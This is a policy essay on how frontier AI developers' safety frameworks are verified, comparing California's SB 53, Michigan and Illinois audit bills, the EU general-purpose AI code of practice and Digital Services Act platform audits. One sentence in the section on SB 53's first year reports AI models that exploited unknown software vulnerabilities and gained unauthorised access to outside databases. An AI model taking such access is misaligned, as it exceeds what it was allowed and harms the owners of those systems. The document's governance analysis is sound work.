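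Suppose a developer's framework promises a test for biological risk before every release. Staff run the test two weeks after a release, but the company announces that it followed its framework. The late test breaches the duty to comply with the framework. The announcement may be a second violation, unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith, perhaps because an internal tracker wrongly showed the test as finished. The Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but would first have to learn that the test was late, which might happen through an employee's report or an investigation after an incident. An auditor could find out just by comparing the date in the test log with the release date.

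An audit requirement would have made a false claim about compliance more likely to be discovered, while the ban on false statements only adds a penalty if the claim is discovered. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without third-party verification, California may end up enforcing SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. This seems right for breaches that outsiders can't see, but it is less persuasive for a missing framework or transparency report, which anyone can notice.

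Disclosure duties may still have had some effect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. It also found that these frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits, numerical thresholds or clear authority to make decisions.

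### The bills in Michigan and Illinois

Two other 2025 bills, Michigan's HB 4668 and Illinois's HB 3506, kept their audit clauses. Both required large developers to hire an outside auditor at least once a year, and Michigan's requirement would have started on 1 January 2026, four years before California's planned date. According to *AI Audits*, both bills required the auditor to check compliance with the developer's protocol and to identify passages too unclear to audit. Michigan's bill also required the same mix of compliance and technical expertise as SB 53's July clause. Its sponsor introduced it three weeks before California's amendment, so the drafters may have worked from a common template.

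Both bills went further than SB 53 on publication. They required the developer to publish the audit report within 90 days, explain any redactions and let the Attorney General see the full version. They also required the auditor to look for signs that the developer had made false statements in its published documents or redacted too much from them. Breaking the audit and publication rules could have cost a developer up to $1 million.

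Neither bill had become law by July 2026, when Illinois enacted its audit requirement through a different bill, SB 315.

### Verification in SB 53's first year

By November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still considered verification unfinished. In their Carnegie study, they call SB 53 a critical first step but conclude that California "will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem". They also want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The need had become more concrete that year, when AI models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

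Two of the study's authors are partly assessing their own idea. Singer helped write the working group's report, and Cuéllar co-led the group and has since joined Anthropic. They have reason to defend the general approach, so their admission that its verification part needs work is more credible.

Without the audit requirement, SB 53 relies mainly on government bodies for verification. Developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and the office also receives incident reports. Because the summaries come from the developers, they do not replace an outside review of the underlying records.

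Ziosi and colleagues also treat the level of detail in frontier AI frameworks as one of the early choices that will shape California's risk management for years. The level of detail determines how much anyone can verify.

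## The EU code of practice: external assessment of models and self-assessment of governance

SB 53 lets developers choose whether to use outside evaluators, but they must report how far those evaluators were involved. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have outsiders test their most capable models before release, with some exceptions. They also agree to check at least once a year whether they are following their own safety frameworks, but they may do this check themselves.

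### The AI Act and the voluntary code

The code builds on the AI Act, an EU regulation in force since August 2024. Article 55 of the Act places extra duties on providers, the companies that put models on the EU market, when their general-purpose models are ones "with systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 1047 and SB 53, and it has no revenue test. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, these providers must evaluate their models to identify and reduce systemic risks, assess and mitigate those risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep their models and infrastructure secure.

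The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to write a more detailed code. The Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* on 10 July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has ten commitments. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, uses them to assess the companies that have signed the code.

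Signing the code is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show some other way that they comply with the Act. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. CSET describes the benefit as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the code is complying with the Act. However, the code's objectives, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, state that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

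The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and it is not on the list. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, so the safety and security chapter probably makes no practical difference to many signatories.

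### External evaluations of models

The chapter's strongest outside check is its requirement that signatories ensure "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" in addition to their own, according to the full text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. This duty applies separately to each systemic risk. Signatories must look for such risks and always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

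A signatory can skip the external evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, known as the safe reference model. For each risk, the company has to show three things:

- it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm;
- the new model scores no higher on short benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities relevant to the risk, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk;
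- it knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

A smaller, cheaper version of a company's flagship model would probably qualify. A new flagship that was clearly more capable overall than its predecessor normally would not, even if its score on a biology benchmark had not changed. The exemption is narrower than its name suggests, but the company makes the comparison itself. It can also choose as its reference any model that was on the market before the code came out, if it knows that model well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable. The reference model does not need to have been evaluated by anyone outside the company.

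The other exception covers a company that cannot find a qualified evaluator. The company must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If it still fails to appoint one, it can release the model, but must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter a good deal, since few organisations can test whether a frontier model would, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. It also gives a company little reason to search harder than the code requires.

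Evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk, skill and experience in testing models, and adequate information security. Those who need access to commercial secrets must agree to protect them. To count as independent, an evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory and must reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control. The signatory chooses the evaluator and would presumably pay it. A firm that got most of its income from one developer would not be financially independent, but the definition does not specify what size of fee would create dependence.

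External evaluators often get only limited access to the models they test, which makes their results less reliable. The chapter requires signatories to give them adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safety mitigations. Testing that version shows what the model could do if an attacker got past its safeguards. Signatories must also provide enough information, computing power, engineering support and time. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

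Outside testing continues after release. Unless the model is similarly safe or safer, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations. It must publish the criteria it uses to select evaluators. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on matters such as user data and public safety, and it cannot normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days (about six weeks).

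None of these evaluators would examine how the company is run.

### External reviews of security

The chapter is less strict about outside checks on security, which would cover how well a company protects its model parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model) from thieves, insiders and the model itself. It calls for regular independent reviews "if internal expertise is inadequate" and "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks".

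The company judges whether its own expertise is adequate, but a weak security team may not notice its own gaps. A large developer with a respected team could reasonably conclude that it needs no outside review. It must still involve outsiders in other ways, such as running bug bounty programmes, where appropriate, that pay people for finding flaws.

A reviewer would also measure the company against a security goal that the company set itself. The goal must cover insiders and non-state attackers. The chapter describes such attackers as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The March 2025 draft of the code would instead have given reviewers a common standard by requiring every signatory to meet at least the third of the security levels devised by RAND, a research organisation.

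### Who checks the framework

The company assesses whether its framework is good enough and whether it has followed it. The text by Samwald and colleagues reads, "Signatories will conduct an appropriate Framework assessment". Signatories must do this within 12 months of putting a model on the market and every 12 months after that, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think that something, such as a serious incident, has materially undermined the framework or their adherence to it.

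The assessment covers how adequate the company's framework is and whether the company has followed it. To assess adequacy, the company considers whether its processes suit the risks of its models, including how it expects to develop and use them over the next year. To assess adherence, it records "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence" since the last assessment, and any steps it needs to take to keep to the framework. If there is a risk of further lapses, it must plan how to fix them. An outside firm doing the same work would be conducting both a compliance audit and an adequacy assessment.

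Outside auditors are optional under the chapter. Signatories must make someone responsible for giving the board "internal and, as appropriate, external assurance" about whether their risk management is adequate. The chapter lists "third-party auditors" among those who could share this responsibility, but only "if available". A signatory that considered outside assurance unnecessary could probably comply without hiring an auditor.

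The chapter does push companies to build stronger internal checks. A large company can satisfy the commitment on responsibilities by doing four things:

- give a board committee or another independent body oversight of systemic risk;
- make suitable executives in research or products responsible for managing it;
- have another executive, who does not run research or products, support and monitor the work;
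- put someone such as a head of internal audit in charge of assurance.

This would be a real change for the many developers with no documented internal audit. An internal auditor can read emails and interview staff more easily than an outsider, but the company under review pays the auditor's salary.

If a signatory ran a promised biological test two weeks late, as in the SB 53 example, it should record the lapse and the reason in its own assessment. An external evaluator might have tested the same model thoroughly without seeing the company's schedule. If the company omitted or downplayed the delay in its assessment, no outsider would be responsible for correcting the record unless the AI Office asked for the documents.

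OpenAI asked California to treat the code's signatories as compliant with state law. If California had agreed, the code would have provided external model testing, which SB 53 does not require, but no substitute for the audit that was then in the bill.

### What the AI Office receives

The AI Office is the only outside body with a right to see every signatory's full framework. Signatories must give it an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework or an update. They do not have to send it their annual assessment, but they must keep track of the main processes and decisions in their risk management so that they can show the AI Office, on request, that they have followed the code. This requirement presumably covers the assessment too.

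The company writes a Model Report for each model and gives it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The report can be redacted only where national security law requires it. It must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, which developments would change that conclusion, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. It must also include the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each, so that readers don't have to rely on the scores alone.

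The Model Report brings the work of outsiders to the AI Office in several ways:

- It includes any available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The evaluators keep control over publication.
- It explains why the company chose its evaluator or, if it used none, which exception applied.
- It describes the access and resources that the evaluators received. The evaluators can send this information to the AI Office themselves, which would make it harder for a company to exaggerate how much access it gave.

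Companies must update the report if something materially undermines their case for accepting the risk, and usually every six months for their most capable models. The AI Office does not approve releases. If it considers that a company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days after the model goes on the market, as long as it supplies an interim version that includes its reasons for proceeding.

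The public gets much less information, because companies publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may leave out commercially sensitive material. CSET thought this would significantly reduce public scrutiny. An independent researcher could read that a company considers a risk acceptable without seeing enough of its reasoning to dispute it.

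### How the drafts changed

The AI Office published the first draft of the code on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The second draft followed on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The table compares the first draft (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2024), the third draft (the same group's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025) and the final text.

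| | First draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment before release | "Sufficient" expert testing, for example by the AI Office and third parties | External assessment of each systemic risk, including model evaluations, with exceptions | External model evaluations, with exceptions |
| Outside review of the framework | Possible, not required | Optional external assurance | Optional external assurance |
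| Company's check on whether it followed the framework | Annual, presented to the board | No general check; included in Model Report updates | At least every 12 months |
| AI Office's part in choosing evaluators | Guidance, where available | Could recognise assessors | None |
| Suggested length of public call for evaluators | None | Two weeks | 20 business days |
| Publication | Framework and reports, with redactions | Information needed to assess and mitigate risks | Summaries, where needed |

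No version required an outside audit of the framework. The first draft came closest, stating that independent assessment "may also involve" expert review of the framework and the reports on each model. It also called for a review of the results in each model report, which would have been external at higher levels of severity. The final code requires neither review.

The third draft would still have given outsiders a broader task than the final code does, because assessing a systemic risk includes more than running tests. An assessor might have questioned the company's account of how an attack could happen, or its conclusion that the remaining risk was acceptable, much as METR questioned Anthropic's reasoning about automated research. Under the final code, the company has to bring in outsiders only for the tests, though it could invite them to do more.

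The first two drafts included the adherence check. The third dropped it after many stakeholders, especially providers, complained that it created paperwork without much benefit. That draft kept a narrower duty to assess adherence when updating a Model Report, and a question about whether there was "strong reason to believe" the company would keep to its framework over the next year. The final code restored a full review of past lapses, so governance checks did not weaken with every draft.

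A smaller change, in the opposite direction, loosened the wording on internal audit. The third draft described an internal audit function that was "organisationally independent" of the company's executives and followed recognised professional standards. This was not strictly compulsory, because companies could have met the commitment in other ways. The final version calls only for an internal audit function "or equivalent" and for assurance activities that are "appropriate". The third draft's wording would have been worth keeping, because the assessors' independence matters a lot when companies assess themselves.

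### The arguments from industry and civil society

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, made the fullest objection to external assessment. It recommended making outside assessment optional because the AI Act requires providers to assess risks but does not prescribe a method, and a recital (an explanatory passage) allows internal or external testing. It added that there were few expert assessors, the science of evaluation was young, and mandatory assessment would use up limited resources without a clear benefit. Industry bodies also called the external risk assessments "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

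The legal point has some merit, since a code meant to help companies comply with the Act arguably shouldn't remove a choice that the Act allows. But signing is voluntary, and a provider that prefers internal testing can try to show compliance another way. It also seems reasonable for a code of good practice to treat outside testing as appropriate for the few models that go beyond what is already on the market.

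The shortage of assessors is a more practical problem, and people used it to argue both for and against requiring outside assessment. The submission proposed encouraging outside assessment only if a model posed additional risks, the company lacked internal expertise and a qualified assessor was available. The European think tank interface wanted it required by default unless a four-week search for an assessor failed. It reasoned that new evaluation organisations would enter the market only if they could count on demand. California's privacy committee made a similar argument for audits that summer.

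The final code is closer to interface's position on testing, and its 20 business days match the four weeks interface proposed, though the proposal may not have been the cause. The code does not include the clear accreditation scheme under the AI Office that interface also requested, and it dropped even the third draft's reference to assessors "recognised by the AI Office". The submission's condition about internal expertise resembles the code's condition for security reviews.

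The submission also opposed a requirement to send the AI Office an adequacy assessment for each new model within four weeks of notifying it that the model met the systemic-risk threshold. It argued that this deadline would often fall before training had finished, so the assessment would give a premature and misleading picture. The final code has no such requirement. The objection to the timing was reasonable, but dropping the requirement also removed an early warning about risks that arise during a model's development.

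The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said the safeguards in the third draft were "considerably diluted" compared with the first. But it welcomed changes since the second draft that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from external assessment.

### The AI Office's powers and fines

The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them was to begin on 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the extra year gave providers time to work with the AI Office on meeting the standards.

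The powers are in the Act itself, so they also apply to companies that did not sign the code. As adopted in 2024, Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough to judge compliance, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and can require access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

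These experts would work for the regulator, which removes the main worry about evaluators picked by the company. But Article 92, like the code, is about evaluating models. To check whether a company had followed its framework, the AI Office would rely mainly on Article 91 and the company's records. It would first need a reason to ask for those records, because the Act does not subject these developers to the routine annual audits that EU law requires of very large online platforms.

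Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, supplies incomplete or misleading information, refuses access to a model or ignores a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Breaking the code is not in itself grounds for a fine. A signatory that skipped its annual framework assessment could be fined only if the Commission showed that it had breached the Act, for example by failing to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The missing assessment would be useful evidence of such a breach. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount of a fine.

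Much depends on whether the AI Office has enough staff to read what it receives and notice what is missing. When the code came out, the experts who had chaired its drafting praised the office's staff but warned that there were too few of them and that they constantly faced urgent deadlines. In their statement, which the Future of Life Institute published with the chapter, they backed a proposal to expand the AI safety unit to 100 people. They also wanted the Commission to recruit technical experts faster and pay them more, as the UK's AI Security Institute had done.

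## Audits under the EU Digital Services Act: what an audit mandate in operation shows

The EU requires outside audits of how large online platforms manage risk, but it has no such requirement for developers of AI models. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Commission can designate a platform or search engine as "very large" if it reaches at least 45 million people in the EU each month, about a tenth of the population. The company must then assess the service's systemic risks every year, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and act to reduce them. It must also pay for an independent audit. Most designated services published audit reports in late 2024 and late 2025, and the third round was still coming out in December 2026. No law on frontier AI has produced a comparable set of audit reports.

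The DSA now also covers a frontier developer's product. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026. The first audit period starts four months after the Commission notifies the company, and the auditor must finish within a year of that start. OpenAI's first audit report should therefore be due around the end of 2027. It will cover ChatGPT's effects on people in the EU, but probably not OpenAI's framework for catastrophic risk.

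### How the law sets up the audit

Article 37 of the DSA lets the platform choose its auditor, within limits. In the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must agree not to sell it any for 12 months afterwards. The auditor may not audit the same platform under the article for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result.

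The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. It defines the ban on other services broadly to include advice on internal controls, training, and one-off tests of content moderation that a company orders for its own use. The ban doesn't cover ordinary financial audits, so the firm that audits a platform's accounts can also do its DSA audit. Several firms can share the work and pool their expertise, but each, including subcontractors, must be independent.

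Before the audit starts, the platform must describe its internal controls and explain who decides what. It must then give the auditor access to data, staff, premises and test systems, and it may not influence the auditor's methods. The audit report includes their contract as an annex. SB 1047 had no comparable list of requirements.

The audit covers all of the DSA's due diligence duties. Article 34 requires platforms to assess their systemic risks, and Article 35 requires them to mitigate those risks. Article 41, the closest to risk governance in the sense used in frontier AI laws, requires a qualified, independent head of compliance who reports directly to management and cannot be removed without prior approval.

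### Assurance levels and audit opinions

The DSA requires auditors to provide reasonable assurance, which the regulation defines as "high but not absolute". At this level, auditors gather enough evidence to state whether the company complied. The lower level, limited assurance, takes less work, and auditors usually conclude only that nothing they saw suggested a breach.

To reach that level, the auditor must first estimate the audit risk, meaning the chance of reaching a wrong conclusion. For example, platforms must promptly tell people who report illegal content what they have decided. The auditor would consider three components of the risk:

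- Inherent risk comes from the task itself. A platform that handles a huge number of reports in many languages will probably send some replies late.
- Control risk is the chance that the platform's own checks fail to catch errors in its records of those replies.
- Detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses the errors too, perhaps because its sample was too small.

The higher the first two, the more testing the auditor has to do to bring down the third.

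The auditor bases its criteria on benchmarks that the platform supplies. But the regulation also requires the auditor to judge whether the platform identified its risks appropriately and whether its measures against them are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". On paper, a DSA audit therefore assesses both compliance and adequacy. These two requirements are hard to reconcile. Under the regulation, if a platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor has reservations about the benchmark, the auditor is supposed to give a pass with comments.

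For each obligation, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Financial auditors distinguish a qualified opinion, which means the accounts are sound except for a stated problem, from an adverse opinion, which means they are wrong as a whole. The DSA puts both under "negative". Some auditors have restored the distinction themselves. The YouTube audit report published by Google (2024) uses "negative – except for" to mean partial compliance, and the Google Play report published by Google (2025) also marks problems the company had since fixed.

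Financial auditors can also issue a disclaimer, in which they decline to give an opinion. The regulation has no such category, but an auditor that cannot reach reasonable assurance must explain why in its report.

An auditor who gives any opinion other than "positive" must also give specific recommendations and a timetable. The platform then has one month to adopt an audit implementation report, in which it sets out what it will do or justifies not following a recommendation. The Commission and a national regulator receive the audit report, and the platform must publish it within three months, with confidential information removed.

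### Results of the first two rounds

Three large accounting firms, EY, KPMG and Deloitte, carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round. According to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. For the other two audits, X hired FTI Consulting and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* pointed out that many of the large firms already had relationships with the platforms.

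In the DSA's first year, most of the audit work went to firms that were already large. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) had predicted that the DSA would lay the foundations of an algorithmic auditing industry, and supporters of AI audits in California and Brussels hoped that a mandate would bring new firms into the market.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) has the fullest count of the results. KPMG sells these audits, so it has an interest in the regime appearing to work well. The table gives KPMG's figures, with the 2024 totals calculated from its percentages.

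| | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published audits | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 (Stripchat) |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 (Snapchat) |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 (Facebook, Instagram) |
| Opinions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Opinions on single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
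| Opinions on single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

Compact's *From regulation to reality* instead counts 18 negative reports in the first round, presumably because it includes the two with no overall opinion. Temu and the pornography site XNXX had to publish reports in the second round but had not done so by December 2025.

The overall opinion is almost useless for comparing platforms because nearly all of them fail. The conclusions on single obligations are more informative. Auditors were most critical of duties with a clear test. In the second round, 43% of conclusions were negative on the duty to notify people promptly of decisions about reported content and tell them how to appeal, compared with 5% on the duty to assess systemic risks and 9% on the duty to mitigate them. This is probably because auditors find it easier to fail a company for a late notice than for a poor judgement,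 though platforms may in fact be better at managing risks to society than at sending notices on time.

Auditors also found that some transparency reports, which platforms must publish about their content moderation, did not match the companies' internal data. Outsiders had long questioned how reliable and complete platforms' data was, according to *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), a study of the first nineteen audits. SB 53 also relies on companies' own published statements, and auditors seem well suited to checking them.

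At least 88% of conclusions were positive on each part of Article 41, which covers the compliance function. But auditors often had to test compliance directly because platforms lacked governance controls. They also noted missing approvals and limited evidence of the function's authority and reporting lines. A positive conclusion is reasonable evidence that a compliance officer exists and reports to the right people, but weaker evidence that managers listen when the officer objects.

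Some results changed a lot from one year to the next. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in 2024 but the highest share of any service in 2025, although it kept the same auditor. The counting method may explain part of this change, because Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion per article and KPMG applied it to every obligation within that article.

### One obligation: how X assessed its own systems

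X's first audit shows how the process works when an auditor is critical. This account comes from Albert (2025), *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, an analysis for the DSA Observatory at the University of Amsterdam.

Article 34(2) requires a platform to consider how its own systems and practices affect systemic risks. These systems and practices include its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data. The delegated regulation requires auditors to check whether the platform identified these factors appropriately and how it analysed them.

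FTI looked for that analysis and found basic gaps in all four areas. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but could not produce it. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves more borderline posts up but limits how widely they spread. X had treated the policy only as a way to reduce risk. FTI thought that leaving more of these posts up might also create risk, and expected X to assess both effects.

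FTI's conclusion was negative, as was its conclusion on Article 35(1), which covers mitigation. No other auditor in the first round gave a negative conclusion on either article.

X declined to implement the recommendations. In its implementation report, X argued that the Commission was still investigating the company, that the scope of the duties was uncertain, and that FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. The DSA allows a platform to refuse a recommendation if it gives reasons, so X met at least the duty to respond.

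For the second round, X replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no conclusion on the obligations the Commission was investigating. According to KPMG, X's second audit contains no negative conclusion on any obligation, yet the overall opinion is negative because of the number of Commission investigations. This seems inconsistent with the regulation, which makes an overall opinion negative only if at least one conclusion is negative. The auditor for Facebook and Instagram faced the same situation and gave no overall opinion.

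### Criticisms and replies

The most serious problem is probably that auditors withhold conclusions while the Commission is investigating. In the first round, auditors declined to conclude on Articles 34 and 35 for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, following a position paper from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. The group's stated reason is that the Commission may have important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that the firms also worry about their own liability if the Commission later contradicts them, and notes that the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel doubts that the practice has a sound legal basis.

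The group's reason is partly persuasive, but reasonable assurance does not require certainty, and a regulator could have evidence about any company that the auditor has not seen. FTI reached conclusions about X while the Commission was investigating it. The practice also means there is no audit where there is most reason to suspect a breach. As of December 2025, the Commission had not formally addressed the practice.

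Albert reviewed all nineteen first-round reports and found that even when auditors reached conclusions on systemic risk, they had mostly checked procedures and paperwork. Platforms must carry out an extra risk assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, for example, recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. They did not decide whether any particular launch should have had an assessment, which would have required them to decide what counts as critical.

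KPMG's analysis attributes the many "positive with comments" conclusions on Articles 34 and 35 to broad wording that is open to subjective interpretation, and recommends more guidance. Deloitte's *Spotlight on the Year 1 DSA audit outcomes* also found that platforms had interpreted the same terms in different ways. It seems unfair to blame auditors alone for vague criteria when the law requires them to start from the client's own benchmarks. But the delegated regulation also requires them to assess whether mitigation measures are effective, and checking the paperwork does not establish that.

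Official guidance may help, but the choice of auditor may matter as much. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that most companies now compare their practices with them. In the third round, FTI found Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors, rejecting its argument that site-wide age checks would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. But FTI had also failed Pornhub on this the year before, when the guidelines were too new to be the main benchmark.

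The third common complaint is that platforms choose their own auditors, and Albert asks whether the platforms have already captured the audits. X's change of auditor looks like a company getting rid of a critic, because X moved from a firm that had judged it while the Commission was investigating to one whose industry group advised against doing so. Changing auditors is not suspicious in itself, since the DSA does not require a platform to keep its auditor and some other EU regimes force companies to rotate theirs. Of the nineteen services in both rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. The other seventeen kept theirs, but that is not evidence of independence, since most of those auditors had been fairly lenient on systemic risk.

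Readers also have trouble telling what an auditor did. Albert reports that researchers have consistently found the auditors' methods and evidence hard to follow, and KPMG agrees that auditors disclosed their testing methods inconsistently. The first-round reports already ran from 109 to 350 pages each, so making them longer would not solve this.

### Audit findings and the Commission's enforcement

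The Commission makes its own legal findings and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. If the audits gave good early warning, the Commission's cases would tend to follow negative audit findings. Its cases on systemic risk have more often concerned issues that auditors had not flagged.

| Service | Auditors on systemic risk | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| AliExpress | No conclusion in 2024 | Fined €550 million in July 2026 for failing to assess and mitigate systemic risks |
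| Temu | No report published by December 2025 | Fined €200 million in 2026 for similar breaches |
| X | Negative in 2024; no conclusion in 2025 where the Commission was investigating | Fined €120 million in December 2025 over transparency; systemic risk then still under investigation |
| Facebook and Instagram | No conclusion in 2024; no overall opinion in 2025 | Preliminary finding in December 2026 on scam advertisements |

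The AliExpress fine is the largest so far under the DSA. *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine* (Corder, 2026) reports that it covered the company's conduct until at least June 2025, a period that includes the first audit. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate. An auditor with broad access to AliExpress's records had examined the same duties and declined to say whether the company had met them. Temu's fine was followed by a further preliminary finding, on its measures against illegal products.

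Meta's case raises the same doubt over a longer period. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission accuses Meta of failing to properly assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements. The ads were viewed billions of times in the EU, and the risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments. Meta can still respond, and the Commission may change its mind. The Commission opened its investigation in April 2024, before the first audit reports came out, so under the industry group's approach the auditor had a reason to stay silent from the start. On the day of its preliminary finding, the Commission also secured binding commitments from Meta on tools for reporting content and appealing decisions, according to Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026).

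The comparison is somewhat unfair to the auditors. Investigations caused most of the auditors' silences, so the two would be expected to coincide. The Commission also picks suspicious cases and can spend years on a single question, while an auditor covers dozens of obligations in a year. Audits may also have helped the Commission in ways that are not public. By January 2026 it had sent platforms 58 formal requests for information, most often about systemic risk, and opened 15 investigations as a result. Nobody outside the Commission can tell how many of those requests began with an audit report. The enforcement record is good evidence that audits cannot replace a regulator, but it does not show how much they help one.

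### What could carry over to frontier developers

The access rules would work for AI developers with few changes, because auditors of frontier developers would also need internal records, interviews with staff and a way to run tests. Attaching the audit contract to the report takes little effort and shows readers what the auditor agreed to examine.

The approach also suits duties that have deadlines and leave records. If a developer ran a promised biological test two weeks late, an auditor under DSA-style rules would have to record the breach even though it was brief. If the audit's conclusion was negative, the developer would have to respond to the recommendations within a month. The auditor's job would be easier in one respect than it is at a platform, which makes too many moderation decisions for anyone to check them all. A frontier developer releases only a few major models a year, so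 the auditor could examine each one.

Judging whether safeguards are adequate is much harder than checking compliance. DSA auditors struggled to judge whether platforms had mitigated risks, even though scams and illegal products leave plenty of evidence. Catastrophic harm from AI has no comparable record, so an auditor could hardly have high confidence that a developer's safeguards against it are effective. A law could sensibly require reasonable assurance on compliance and a separate expert opinion on adequacy, with its uncertainties stated.

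If AI developers are also audited against their own benchmarks, a published framework at least gives the auditor and the public the same text to work from. But a developer can rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did with its biological threshold, and an auditor who measures only against the new version would pass the developer. The DSA's "positive with comments" opinion would let the auditor object without failing the company, but an auditor probably can't do more than that unless the law sets a minimum standard.

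If legislators copied the ban on other services word for word, an evaluation firm that had tested a developer's models in the past year would probably be barred from auditing it, because the ban covers tests that a company orders for its own use. The firm could not work on the audit as a subcontractor either, since subcontractors must also be independent. This would rule out many of the partnerships between accounting and evaluation firms that Homewood and colleagues proposed. A narrower ban might cover only firms whose own tests or advice the audit would have to judge.

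Legislators should probably not copy the single overall opinion, because readers learn little from it when 19 of 23 services fail. They should also decide in advance what an auditor does during a government investigation. If a law required auditors to reach a conclusion from the evidence they have seen and to note that an investigation is open, it would avoid the gaps in the Facebook and AliExpress audits. To stop developers from replacing auditors who criticize them, a law could require a developer to explain any change of auditor to the regulator or get the regulator's consent.

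The annual cycle would be slow for AI. The second Google Play audit covered the year to 31 May 2025, and the second-round reports came out about six months later, around the end of November. In that time a frontier developer might release a new model and revise its framework. An annual audit could still find that a developer repeatedly ran tests late, but the report would usually come too late to affect the release of the model it describes.

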